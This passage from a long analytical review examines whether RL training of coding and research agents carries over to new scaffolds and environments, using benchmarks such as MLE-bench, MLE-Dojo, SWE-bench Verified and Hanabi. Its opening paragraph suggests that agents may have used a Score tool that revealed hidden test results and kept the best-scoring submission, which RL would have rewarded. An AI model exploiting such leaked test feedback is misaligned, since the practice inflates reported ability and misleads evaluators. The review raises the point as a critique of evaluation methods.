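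The agent may also have received feedback on its test scores in the ReAct tests. Zhou and colleagues instruct it in the ReAct prompt to grade its submission with a tool called Score and keep refining until it is satisfied. The prompt's example is a cactus-spotting competition from the test set, so the tool was probably available during testing. MLE-bench's own checker reports only whether a file is valid. If Score returned results on the hidden labels, the agent could try several versions and keep the one that scored best, and RL would have rewarded doing so. The base models had the same tool, so the comparison is fair, but part of the gain could come from better use of feedback that a real competitor would not get.

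### AIDE and AIRA

Zhou and colleagues next ran the 14B and 30B models in AIDE and AIRA, two scaffolds that build and compare many candidate programs. Both use validation scores to choose what to work on, so the doubt about the Score tool should not apply. The 22 competitions are the same, and valid submissions are again in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | AIDE | 6 (22) | 4 (22) | 7 (22) |
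| 14B | AIRA | 2 (22) | 3 (21) | 5 (22) |
| 30B | AIDE | 3 (21) | 3 (22) | 3 (22) |
| 30B | AIRA | 4 (19) | 3 (22) | 6 (22) |
| Total of 88 | | 15 (84) | 13 (87) | 21 (88) |

In AIDE, the base and RL-trained versions of the 30B model each won three medals and beat the median four times, and the trained version won fewer golds. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that the RL models consistently exceed the base models in every combination of scaffold and benchmark. Their comparison also leaves out the 8B model, and the table's caption lists a third scaffold, ML-Master, but the table has no results for it.

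Even so, these results are better evidence of skill than the ReAct ones. AIDE and AIRA do much of the work of getting a program to run, so the base models already submitted valid files in 84 of 88 runs, and better formatting could add little. The 14B model had no room to improve on formatting, since both versions submitted 22 valid files in both scaffolds, yet its medals rose from eight to 12. Unless the four extra medals are luck, something other than formatting must have changed.

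The 88 runs cover the same 22 competitions four times and involve only two trained models, so luck is harder to rule out than the total suggests. The consistency of the results is more persuasive than their size. Counting the ReAct tests, Zhou and colleagues compared an RL model with its base model seven times on MLE-bench-Lite. The RL model won more medals six times and tied once.

The choice of scaffold can still matter more than the training. Moving the untrained 14B model from AIRA to AIDE raised its medal count from two to six, a bigger change than RL produced in any comparison. The trained 30B model won six medals in ReAct and AIRA but three in AIDE.

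### MLE-Dojo and the SFT collapse

The other benchmark, MLE-Dojo, measures how an agent ranks against the human competitors instead of awarding medals. A submission in position p on a leaderboard of N entries scores

s = 1 − p/N,

so position 250 of 1,000 scores 0.75, reported as 75. The benchmark calculates this separately for Kaggle's public and private leaderboards and averages the two. The result, called HumanRank, gives credit for small improvements that would not change a medal count.

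Zhou and colleagues tested on 62 MLE-Dojo tasks. They describe these tasks as additional but do not list them, so it is hard to tell how new the tasks are. MLE-Dojo took 68 of its more than 200 competitions from MLE-bench. MLE-Dojo's 50-task test set includes 21 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench-Lite and at least two that SandMLE used as seeds, one on diseased cassava leaves and one on museum artworks.

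The evaluation used two scaffolds, AIDE and MLE-Dojo's own MLE-Agent. MLE-Agent allows 15 steps, and at each step the model must reply with a single JSON action and no other text. Under these rules, the SFT models' valid submissions fell from 17 to two for the 14B model and from 44 to 11 for the 30B model. The SFT models had been trained on transcripts in a different format, with tags around the code, and had probably overfitted to it. The 30B SFT model's few valid submissions were about as good as the base model's, so the damage was mostly to its ability to make a valid submission.

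The RL models trained in the same tagged format, yet they submitted more valid files under MLE-Agent than the base models did. One plausible reason is that RL strengthens behaviour the model already shows in its own attempts, while SFT shifts it towards another model's way of writing. The contrast with SFT is large and is the clearest scaffold result in the paper. It also matters for tests of coding agents in new scaffolds, where a model can lose most of its score just by using the wrong format.

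### Valid runs and good runs

RL raised HumanRank in all four MLE-Dojo comparisons, by up to 32.4%. To see where the gains come from, each score can be split into two factors:

HumanRank = share of runs that are valid × mean score of the valid runs.

This holds only if invalid runs count as zero. Zhou and colleagues define HumanRank in an appendix but don't state how they treat invalid runs. Zero is the natural reading, because in MLE-Dojo an agent gets a position score only for a valid submission. The 14B SFT model's results also fit this reading. It has two valid runs and an overall score of 0.65. If that score averaged only the valid runs, both would be at the very bottom of the leaderboard. Counting the other 60 runs as zero gives the two valid runs a more believable mean of about 20.

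| Model and scaffold | Version | Valid runs of 62 | HumanRank | Mean score of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | Base | 17 | 9.62 | 35.1 |
| | SFT | 2 | 0.65 | 20.2 |
| | RL | 25 | 12.55 | 31.1 |
| 14B, AIDE | Base | 46 | 37.73 | 50.9 |
| | SFT | 39 | 27.51 | 43.7 |
| | RL | 47 | 37.86 | 49.9 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | Base | 44 | 29.12 | 41.0 |
| | SFT | 11 | 7.34 | 41.4 |
| | RL | 52 | 38.56 | 46.0 |
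| 30B, AIDE | Base | 37 | 25.99 | 43.6 |
| | SFT | 41 | 28.14 | 42.6 |
| | RL | 48 | 28.72 | 37.1 |

The headline gain of 32.4% is for the 30B model in MLE-Agent, where RL raised the number of valid runs by 18% and their mean score by 12%. In the other three comparisons, the mean score of valid runs fell, so any gain came entirely from having more valid runs. The 14B model in AIDE gained only 0.13 points. Across all four comparisons, RL increased the number of valid runs from 144 to 172 of 248, while their mean score fell from 44.1 to 42.4.

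The mean score could fall even if the solutions didn't get worse, because the tasks on which only the trained model produced a valid file may be harder. If RL didn't change scores on the tasks the base model could already complete, the 11 extra tasks for the 30B model in AIDE would need to average about 15 to produce the reported total. The eight extra tasks for the 14B model in MLE-Agent would need to average about 23. Both figures are plausible for hard tasks, so the results are consistent with RL making the models more reliable without otherwise changing them.

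The same calculation gives a different result for the 30B model in MLE-Agent. Its eight extra tasks would need to average 73 to explain the gain alone, but even Claude-4.5-Sonnet averaged only 59 on its valid runs. The trained model therefore probably also improved on tasks that the base model could already complete. This is the only MLE-Dojo result that suggests better solutions, and MLE-Agent returns a score after every submission.

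Reliability is worth having, since an agent that finishes 52 of 62 tasks is more useful than one that finishes 44. But once every run is valid, further training of this kind can't improve the agent.

### What comparing with the base model cancels out

Many winning write-ups, code and discussions from Kaggle competitions are public, and Qwen3 was probably pretrained on some of them. Memorised solutions raise the scores of both the base model and the trained model, so comparing the two removes some of the advantage but may not remove all of it.

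Let k be the share of test tasks for which the base model has memorised a good solution. Let r(M) be the chance that model M wins a medal on one of those tasks, and u(M) its chance on the rest. Its expected medal rate is

S(M) = k·r(M) + (1 − k)·u(M),

and the gain from training, with B for the base model and T for the trained one, is

S(T) − S(B) = k·[r(T) − r(B)] + (1 − k)·[u(T) − u(B)].

Contamination cancels out if r is the same before and after training, but r depends on more than what the model has memorised. To win a medal with a memorised solution, an agent has to recall it, write it as working code, fix the errors and submit a valid file. SandMLE's training improves at least some of these steps. Suppose Qwen3 has memorised good solutions to ten of the 22 test competitions and wins no medals on the other 12. If training raises the number of memorised solutions it turns into medals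 from three to six, it gains three medals, as many as the 30B model did, without getting any better at unfamiliar problems.

A study of mathematics problems shows that RL can produce gains of this sort. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

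Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with random rewards, which give each answer a 50% chance of a point whether it is right or wrong. These rewards contain no information about mathematics, but Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. The same training did little for Llama or made it worse. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve remembered answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes more generally that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

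The parallel with SandMLE is loose. Wu and colleagues studied an older generation of Qwen, and a mathematics answer is a few characters long, whereas a Kaggle solution is a program that has to run. Memorised test labels are also less of a threat, because MLE-bench requires agents to generate their predictions with a trained model. But an agent can still benefit from remembering the approach, such as which pretrained network won or which feature mattered. Chan and colleagues found no such inflation when they checked GPT-4o, but they acknowledge that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect. Zhou and colleagues report no similar checks for Qwen3. With fairly little effort, they could disguise the 22 competition descriptions, as Chan and colleagues did, and see whether the gain over the base model remains.

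Qwen3 cannot have memorised the 64 synthetic tasks kept for validation, because they did not exist when it was trained. The average reward on these tasks rose during SandMLE training for all three models, so the models learned something that recall cannot explain. How much they learned is unclear, because a valid file with correct tags earns a reward of 0.4, and the validation tasks come from the same pipeline as the training tasks. Zhou and colleagues plot the valid submission rate and the total reward, but not how often each model passed the medal thresholds. The number of validation tasks on which each model passed the silver or gold threshold, before and after training, would show whether the solutions improved.

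## Orchard, DCAS and Hanabi: when a trained agent changes scaffold

SandMLE's results in AIDE and AIRA come from 22 competitions, so each medal rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Software engineering agents can be tested more precisely, because their main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks and a standard error of about two points. In each task, the agent gets a description of a real GitHub issue and a copy of the project from that time, and has to change the code to pass hidden tests. Researchers can give one model the same 500 issues in several scaffolds, so that only the scaffold changes.

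### The same issues in three scaffolds

*Orchard* compares three trained models in three scaffolds. OpenHands is a large, full-featured scaffold and the source of most open training data for coding agents. mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of code and gives the model little more than a command line. Kimi-CLI is a command-line assistant from the lab Moonshot, and none of the three models' developers collected training data in it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

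| Model | OpenHands, Verified | mini-swe-agent, Verified | mini-swe-agent, Multilingual | Kimi-CLI, Verified | Kimi-CLI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0 | Malformed | Malformed | Malformed | Malformed |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4 | 54.9 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 20.1 |

The three models score about the same in OpenHands. Outside OpenHands, Scale-SWE wrote tool calls that the scaffolds could not read, so it has no score there. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls, but its score fell by 58.8 points in Kimi-CLI. *Orchard* calls this dependence on the training scaffold "lock-in". Orchard-SWE, which trained on runs from both OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, lost 19.3 points from its best score.

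The OpenHands scores for the two rival models come from those models' papers, and *Orchard* elsewhere lists the 62.4% under a different scaffold, SWE-agent. That doesn't matter much, because the team ran both of the tests that show the fall from 54.9% to 3.6%.

More importantly, the table doesn't show how much of the benefit of training carried over to another scaffold. Measuring that requires the base model's score in the same scaffold. Orchard-SWE's base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, solved 22.0% of the issues in OpenHands, so training added 40.1 points there. *Orchard* gives no score for the base model in Kimi-CLI. If it would also solve 22% there, Orchard-SWE kept a gain of 23 points, a little over half. If Kimi-CLI is simply hard for models of this size, the base model would score lower, and Orchard-SWE kept more of its gain.

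Two of the columns change the task. SWE-bench Multilingual has the same kind of issue in other programming languages. With mini-swe-agent as the scaffold in both tests, Orchard-SWE fell from 64.3% on Verified to 51.0% on Multilingual, and OpenSWE-32B fell from 54.9% to 28.7%. Both models lost more points when moved from mini-swe-agent to Kimi-CLI than when moved to new languages. The two kinds of drop are not quite comparable, because the Multilingual issues may just be harder, whereas the Kimi-CLI test uses the same issues as Verified, so their difficulty can't explain the lower score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line jobs other than fixing issues and also uses a different scaffold from mini-swe-agent, so it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the scaffold.

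How well RL gains carry over to new tasks seems to depend on how much SFT came before. After SFT on the full training set, RL raised Orchard-SWE's score on Verified from 64.3% to 67.5%, but its Multilingual score fell slightly. After SFT on only 512 runs, RL added 2.0 points on Verified and 6.7 on Multilingual. *Orchard* suggests that heavy SFT may narrow the model's behaviour, which RL then reinforces.

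### One training scaffold or two

The three models differ in base model, data and teacher, so the comparison can't show that the training scaffold caused the collapse. A smaller experiment in *Orchard* comes much closer to showing this. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, solved issues in two scaffolds. The team then trained two copies of the base model, each on about 12,000 successful runs from one of the scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of Verified issues that each copy solved.

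| Training scaffold | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

The teacher, the source of the issues and the number of runs were the same, so the scaffold was the only planned difference. The model trained in mini-swe-agent lost its entire gain in OpenHands, where it scored 19.0% compared with the base model's 22.0%.

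Yet mini-swe-agent runs seem to be useful in OpenHands when the model also knows how to operate OpenHands. Of the 107,185 runs in Orchard-SWE's full training set, 12,213 (11%) come from OpenHands and the rest come from mini-swe-agent. The OpenHands-trained copy in the small experiment had about as many OpenHands runs, but it scored 53.5% in OpenHands, while Orchard-SWE scored 62.1%. The mini-swe-agent runs therefore probably contributed to the higher score. This comparison is looser than the small experiment, because the full set also has a second teacher and more varied issues.

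### Gains over the base model in four scaffolds

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) report the base model scores missing from *Orchard*. They built a program that translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so that almost any model can run in an unmodified scaffold. They used it to test models in OpenHands, mini-swe-agent, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant) and OpenCode (an open-source equivalent). The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, with gains over the base model in brackets.

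| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
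| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that every trained model does worse in at least one scaffold it did not train in, and that base models vary less in percentage points. Proportionally, though, the base model Qwen3-32B's score falls by 72% from its best scaffold to its worst, more than for two of the three models trained from it. The trained models' wider spread in percentage points is partly due to their higher best scores.

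Outside OpenHands, the trained models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models were trained only on OpenHands runs. In the other three scaffolds they gained an average of 12.4 points over their base models, about half of their 24.1-point gain in OpenHands. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. The one loss was in OpenCode, because it could not read SWE-Lego's tool calls and most of the runs contained no usable action.

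These results are hard to reconcile with the total loss in *Orchard*'s small experiment, although that loss came from moving in the opposite direction, from mini-swe-agent to OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested the move from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent. *Orchard*'s OpenHands-trained copy scored 28.0% in mini-swe-agent, compared with 14.0% for a close relative of its base model, so that copy may have kept a real gain too. The easier direction probably depends on the scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues cite a report on the model Qwen3-Coder-Next in which training in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

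Training in many formats does not remove the problem either. Nex-N1, which was trained in varied formats, did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but gained less than eight points in each of the other two scaffolds.

### Training on plans

Thangarajah and colleagues think models depend on their training scaffold mainly because scaffolds handle planning differently. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning through the run, and mini-swe-agent has no planning structure. A model trained in one scaffold may learn scaffold-specific habits about when to stop exploring, how to divide up the work and what to do after a failure.

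In an initial test of how much plans matter, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, solved 42.8% of issues in Claude Code without a plan and 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first. With plans from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 57.8%. Better plans help, but part of the benefit may come from extra exploration, because the planner could take up to 500 turns to look through the code before the usual 100 turns of work began.

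Next, they had another open model, GLM-4.7, plan and solve issues in Claude Code, and kept 576 successful runs. SFT on both the planning and solving phases of these runs produced the trained model in the table below. The scores are again the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Scaffold | Plan first? | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (training) | No | 42.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
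| | Yes | 48.2 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Code 2.1.73 (newer) | No | Not reported | 54.6 | Unknown |
| | Yes | Not reported | 57.2 | Unknown |
| OpenCode | No | 46.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 |
| | Yes | 47.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | No | 35.4 | 39.2 | 3.8 |
| | Yes | 37.2 | 42.4 | 5.2 |

Thangarajah and colleagues highlight larger gains on unseen scaffolds, of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent. They compare the trained model with a plan to the base model without one, so these gains include the benefit of planning at test time as well as that of training. They make the same comparison for the newer release of Claude Code, but take the base score from the older release. The trained model clearly still works after the update, but the update might have helped the base model too.

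The like-for-like gains are all positive, but they are much smaller in the unseen scaffolds than in Claude Code. With one attempt per issue, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three percentage points if the runs are independent. The OpenCode gains are eight and ten issues out of 500, which could easily be luck. The gains in mini-swe-agent, the scaffold least like Claude Code, are more convincing, at 19 and 26 issues.

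Even if those gains are real, they may not come from planning. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a comparison model on execution alone, or on bad plans, so the gains could come from training on successful repairs of any kind. SWE-Lego makes this more plausible, because it gained 29.6 points in mini-swe-agent without any special planning data. In favour of planning, a version trained only on the planning phase reached 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan at test time, about the same as the version trained on both phases. However, Thangarajah and colleagues did not test the planning-only version in other scaffolds.

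### What Hanabi separates

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must work out their own hand from limited hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on it in teams of two to five. The game suits scaffold experiments because a scaffold can do more or less of the reasoning. It can list on every turn what each hidden card could still be, or leave the model to track this over 60 turns or more.

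*Playing with Fire*, a study listed for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses three such scaffolds to test what a model learns from RL. A four-billion-parameter model was trained with RL in scaffolds that supply a lot of information. It improved greatly in those, but not in a held-out scaffold that requires basic knowledge of the game, probably because it had learned to use information that the new scaffold didn't supply. More RL in one scaffold sometimes made the model worse in another it had also trained in. The study calls improvements that don't carry over to other scaffolds "scaffold-local gains".

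A 120-billion-parameter model trained in a comparable way improved in all the held-out scaffolds. It already played Hanabi better than the smaller model before RL, and *Playing with Fire* concludes that transfer between scaffolds depends on prior competence at the task. That is a reasonable explanation, but the larger model is 30 times the size and surely differs in other ways. A more convincing test would be to teach some copies of one model the rules and basic strategy, then give every copy the same RL.

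The third outcome is that later training becomes easier. The study introduces FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 problems in which the model has to reconstruct what a player can know about the hidden cards. The small base model almost never solved one at the first attempt. Training on these problems did not give it a tracking skill that worked immediately in other scaffolds. But when the model later had to learn state tracking and move rating together, starting from the FIREWORKS-trained model took about half as many steps to reach the same reward as starting from the base model. After FIREWORKS training, the share of hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also rose from 0.15 to 0.37, and further RL on Hanabi raised it to 0.61.

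Testing a model in a new scaffold before training it there would miss this third benefit, because a model can fail that test and still be a better starting point for training in that scaffold. The saving is smaller than it looks, though, if the FIREWORKS training is counted too.

### Adding memory to a trained model

A scaffold can also change when a module is added. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run a courier business in a simulated city. One version trained with ordinary RL. The other also wrote a summary of its progress every eight actions and used it in later decisions. They then added modules for reasoning or memory without further training. The table shows hourly profit.

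| Modules at test time | No RL | Ordinary RL | RL with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory only | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Debate between agents | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| ReAct | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct and DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| ReAct and MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct and OpenClaw memory | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

Both forms of RL helped in every row, so the training carried over to changed scaffolds, but the size of the gain varied widely. Ordinary RL added 8.87 to the hourly profit with basic memory but only 1.13 with MemoryBank, which stores past runs and lessons from them. MemoryBank helped the untrained model but slightly hurt the trained one. RL may have taught the model some of the same guidance that the memory supplies, in which case the gain from using both would be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

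Chen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a model trained on plain observations hasn't learned to use retrieved notes. The summary-trained model's results support this, since all three richer memories raised its profit. No simple rule covers every added module, though, because the ordinary RL model got its best result with debate. The table has no error ranges and covers one small model in one simulation, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

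A personal assistant agent in *Orchard* also did well with extra scaffold features it had trained with. It trained in both a simple ReAct scaffold and ZeroClaw, which can start subagents and shorten its own history. It completed 31.7% of tasks in all three attempts in the simple scaffold and 41.0% in ZeroClaw. Its base model gained fewer percentage points, rising from 14.3% to 20.5%. Neither scaffold was new to the trained agent, however, and the team generated some of its training tasks from tasks in the test benchmark.

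### Code repair without an agent

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of lock-in. In one stage of RL, its 30-billion-parameter model was given an issue and the parts of the code likely to need changing, and wrote a repair without acting as an agent. Another model graded the repair. After this stage, the average score on SWE-bench Verified over four attempts per issue rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a similar fixed procedure, and from 49.8% to 50.8% in the OpenHands agent scaffold.

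An extra point in OpenHands is five issues out of 500, so this result alone is weak evidence. The same team saw a similar gain in an earlier SFT experiment, where adding examples from the fixed procedure to the agent runs used for training raised the OpenHands score from 48.9% to 49.9%. The share of issues solved at least once in four attempts rose from 62.8% to 65.2%.

The model already knew OpenHands from SFT, so neither experiment tests an unseen scaffold. That probably explains why the result differs from *Orchard*'s small experiment. A model can use better code repair in a scaffold it already knows how to operate, however the code to repair was chosen, but it may not get far enough to use that skill if it has never learned the scaffold's format. Orchard-SWE's high score in OpenHands after training mostly on mini-swe-agent runs fits the same explanation.

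### How far this carries to research agents

Research agents face the same risk of format failure, as the collapse of SandMLE's SFT models showed. A very low score in a new scaffold may therefore be a poor measure of an agent's ability to plan experiments.

Lock-in is probably weaker in the strongest models, since the Hanabi results suggest that prior competence helps. Thangarajah and colleagues note that a strong frontier model can solve over 74% of SWE-bench Verified issues even in the very simple mini-swe-agent scaffold. Most research-agent training experiments use much smaller models.

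Scaffolds for research agents also differ in which decisions they leave to the model, while coding scaffolds mostly do not. The coding scaffolds in *DCAS* all run a similar loop, in which the model chooses each action and reads the result. In AIDE and AIRA, the scaffold's code makes some of those choices, such as which earlier program to improve. Moving a research agent from ReAct to AIDE therefore changes what the agent has to decide as well as the format. An agent could do well in AIDE because it writes good programs, even if it had learned nothing about directing a long investigation.

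Changing the scaffold also does not remove contamination, because a model that remembers the public fix for an issue can use it in any scaffold it knows how to operate. Success in an unseen scaffold is good evidence that an agent is not tied to one format, but it does not show that the agent can solve a problem whose answer it has never seen.

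## Agents trained in one environment and tested in others

Improvement in a new environment is better evidence of a general skill than improvement with a new scaffold, because a new environment changes the goal, the observations and the available actions, while a new scaffold does not change the underlying problem. Xi and colleagues tested for such improvement in the shopping simulator WebShop, the search environment SearchQA, the household simulator ALFWorld, the grid world BabyAI and TextCraft, where the agent makes Minecraft items. Their full results cover two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained in one environment at a time.

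### Every pairing of five environments

The table gives each base model's score out of 100 and the change in points after training. Held-in gains are in bold.

| Model and training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base score | 15.30 | 23.66 | 14.50 | 13.19 | 61.83 | |
| 3B, WebShop | **+72.56** | +2.18 | +4.00 | +9.87 | +9.08 | +6.29 |
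| 3B, SearchQA | +7.67 | **+18.13** | +8.25 | −1.06 | +3.89 | +4.69 |
| 3B, TextCraft | −0.84 | −1.50 | **+59.38** | −2.19 | +1.90 | −0.66 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | +6.56 | −0.16 | +10.38 | **+78.62** | +2.85 | +4.91 |
| 3B, BabyAI | +13.06 | −1.03 | +2.25 | −8.69 | **+24.72** | +1.40 |
| 7B, base score | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
| 7B, WebShop | **+57.91** | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 | +4.75 |
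| 7B, SearchQA | +18.48 | **+14.93** | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 | +5.91 |
| 7B, TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | **+47.25** | +4.94 | +10.95 | +6.65 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | **+65.44** | +5.91 | +3.13 |
| 7B, BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | **+21.79** | −3.23 |

Held-in gains average 50.7 points for the 3B model and 41.5 for the 7B model, while held-out gains average 3.3 and 3.4. The gap is widest for the 3B model trained in ALFWorld, but most rows in the table show the same pattern. Gains transfer far more easily within an environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

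Training in SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 7.67 points for the 3B model and 18.48 for the 7B model. Both environments involve searching. In one example, the base model pasted its whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and chose the right product. But better searching is only part of the explanation, because training in WebShop added only about two points in SearchQA, and training the 3B model in BabyAI, which has no search, helped it in WebShop more than training in SearchQA did.

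The test environment seems to matter at least as much as the training environment. Scores rose in all 16 held-out tests on TextCraft and BabyAI, but in six of 16 on SearchQA and ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer poorly to SearchQA and ALFWorld because both check actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action. Strictness can't be the whole reason, though, because TextCraft also checks actions strictly and rewards only complete success.

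Each score is an average over eight attempts per task, but an experiment with two training environments suggests that repeating the training could still change the results a lot. A 7B model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63 in TextCraft and 24.06 in ALFWorld. A model trained in the reverse order scored 25.00 and 14.06. Xi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to starting with the easier environment, but with only one model per order, ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

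A model that transfers poorly to a new environment can still learn it through later training. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly higher than the model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.50 to 86.32.

### A list of valid actions

After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, the largest loss in the table. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. However, the 3B model's WebShop score nearly doubled after training with the same list.

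A student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training two copies of the 3B model in BabyAI with the same data and RL algorithm. One copy received the list at every turn, and the other received only general examples of how to write an action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the BabyAI score rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. In ALFWorld, both copies scored 0.013, the same as the untrained model.

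The students also hid the list during a BabyAI test. The copy trained with the list scored 0.273, the copy trained without it scored 0.281, and the untrained model scored 0.188. The small gap between the two trained copies suggests that training with the list didn't make the model strongly dependent on it. Adding a similar list to ALFWorld didn't help either copy.

These results count against the action-list explanation, but they don't settle what happened to the 7B model in WebShop, because the students tested neither that model nor that environment. ALFWorld scores also had almost no room to fall, since 0.013 is one game out of 80, so the test could not have detected much harm. The training added only about five points in BabyAI, compared with 24.72 for the 3B model in the original study, so both copies may have trained too little to become dependent on anything.

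The students think models instead learn from BabyAI to act on the nearest suitable object, a habit that fails when a chore has several steps. In one ALFWorld game, their trained model looked in the fridge for an apple, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to heat and cool it. This explanation is plausible too, but it also comes from reading transcripts and needs its own experiment. One could test the effect of the action list directly by training several 7B models in BabyAI with the list and several without it, then comparing them in WebShop.

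### State information and planning

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well a model performs in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Two properties seemed to matter. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. Planning complexity is how many actions the task needs, measured by the average number of steps, counting each failure as 50 steps, the maximum.

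The table shows results for models that had SFT before RL. The last column gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, across the three environments not used in RL.

| RL environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Held-in gain | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
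| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in any of the four environments lowered average held-out scores, but the two environments that combine long states with long plans lowered them least, so these two properties predict smaller losses. Including a second set of models trained without SFT, 16 of 18 held-out scores were below the starting model's.

The starting models may explain why these results are worse than Xi and colleagues' small average gains. Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues first gave it 20 steps of RL there. When it fell from 34.4% to 15.2%, it was losing a skill it had only just learned. The Qwen models had no such recent training.

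Four environments are very few for finding a pattern. ALFWorld's average of 42.0 steps is also close to SciWorld's 43.5, so planning complexity does little to separate the worst environment from the best. ALFWorld had by far the largest held-in gain, so models may also forget more when they learn more. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the held-in gain reached 68.4 points. The Sokoban model still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop models on held-out tests, so the amount learned alone does not explain the differences.

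They also tested the effect of state information directly by adding irrelevant text, such as descriptions of unrelated objects, to about half of the training attempts. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, and the average rise was 2.8 points. This is better evidence than the correlation because the tasks and rewards stayed the same. But 14 of the 15 scores remained below the starting model's. One of the suggested additions to ALFWorld is a monitor showing a random WebShop page. If the training used it, the model saw text from a test environment, which could have contributed to its rise from 15.2% to 23.8% in WebShop.

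Step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference in some tests. When trained without it, the ALFWorld model improved slightly more in ALFWorld but succeeded on only 0.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% when trained with it. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the model trained without reasoning also had to act without it there.

Longer chains of reasoning also helped in *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), where agents learned to search by answering questions about fictional worlds, whose articles came from fixed rules and templates. The number of facts an agent had to link affected transfer to real search benchmarks more than other kinds of difficulty did. The agents improved on those benchmarks, so longer chains can be associated with gains as well as smaller losses.

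### Transfer at increasing distances

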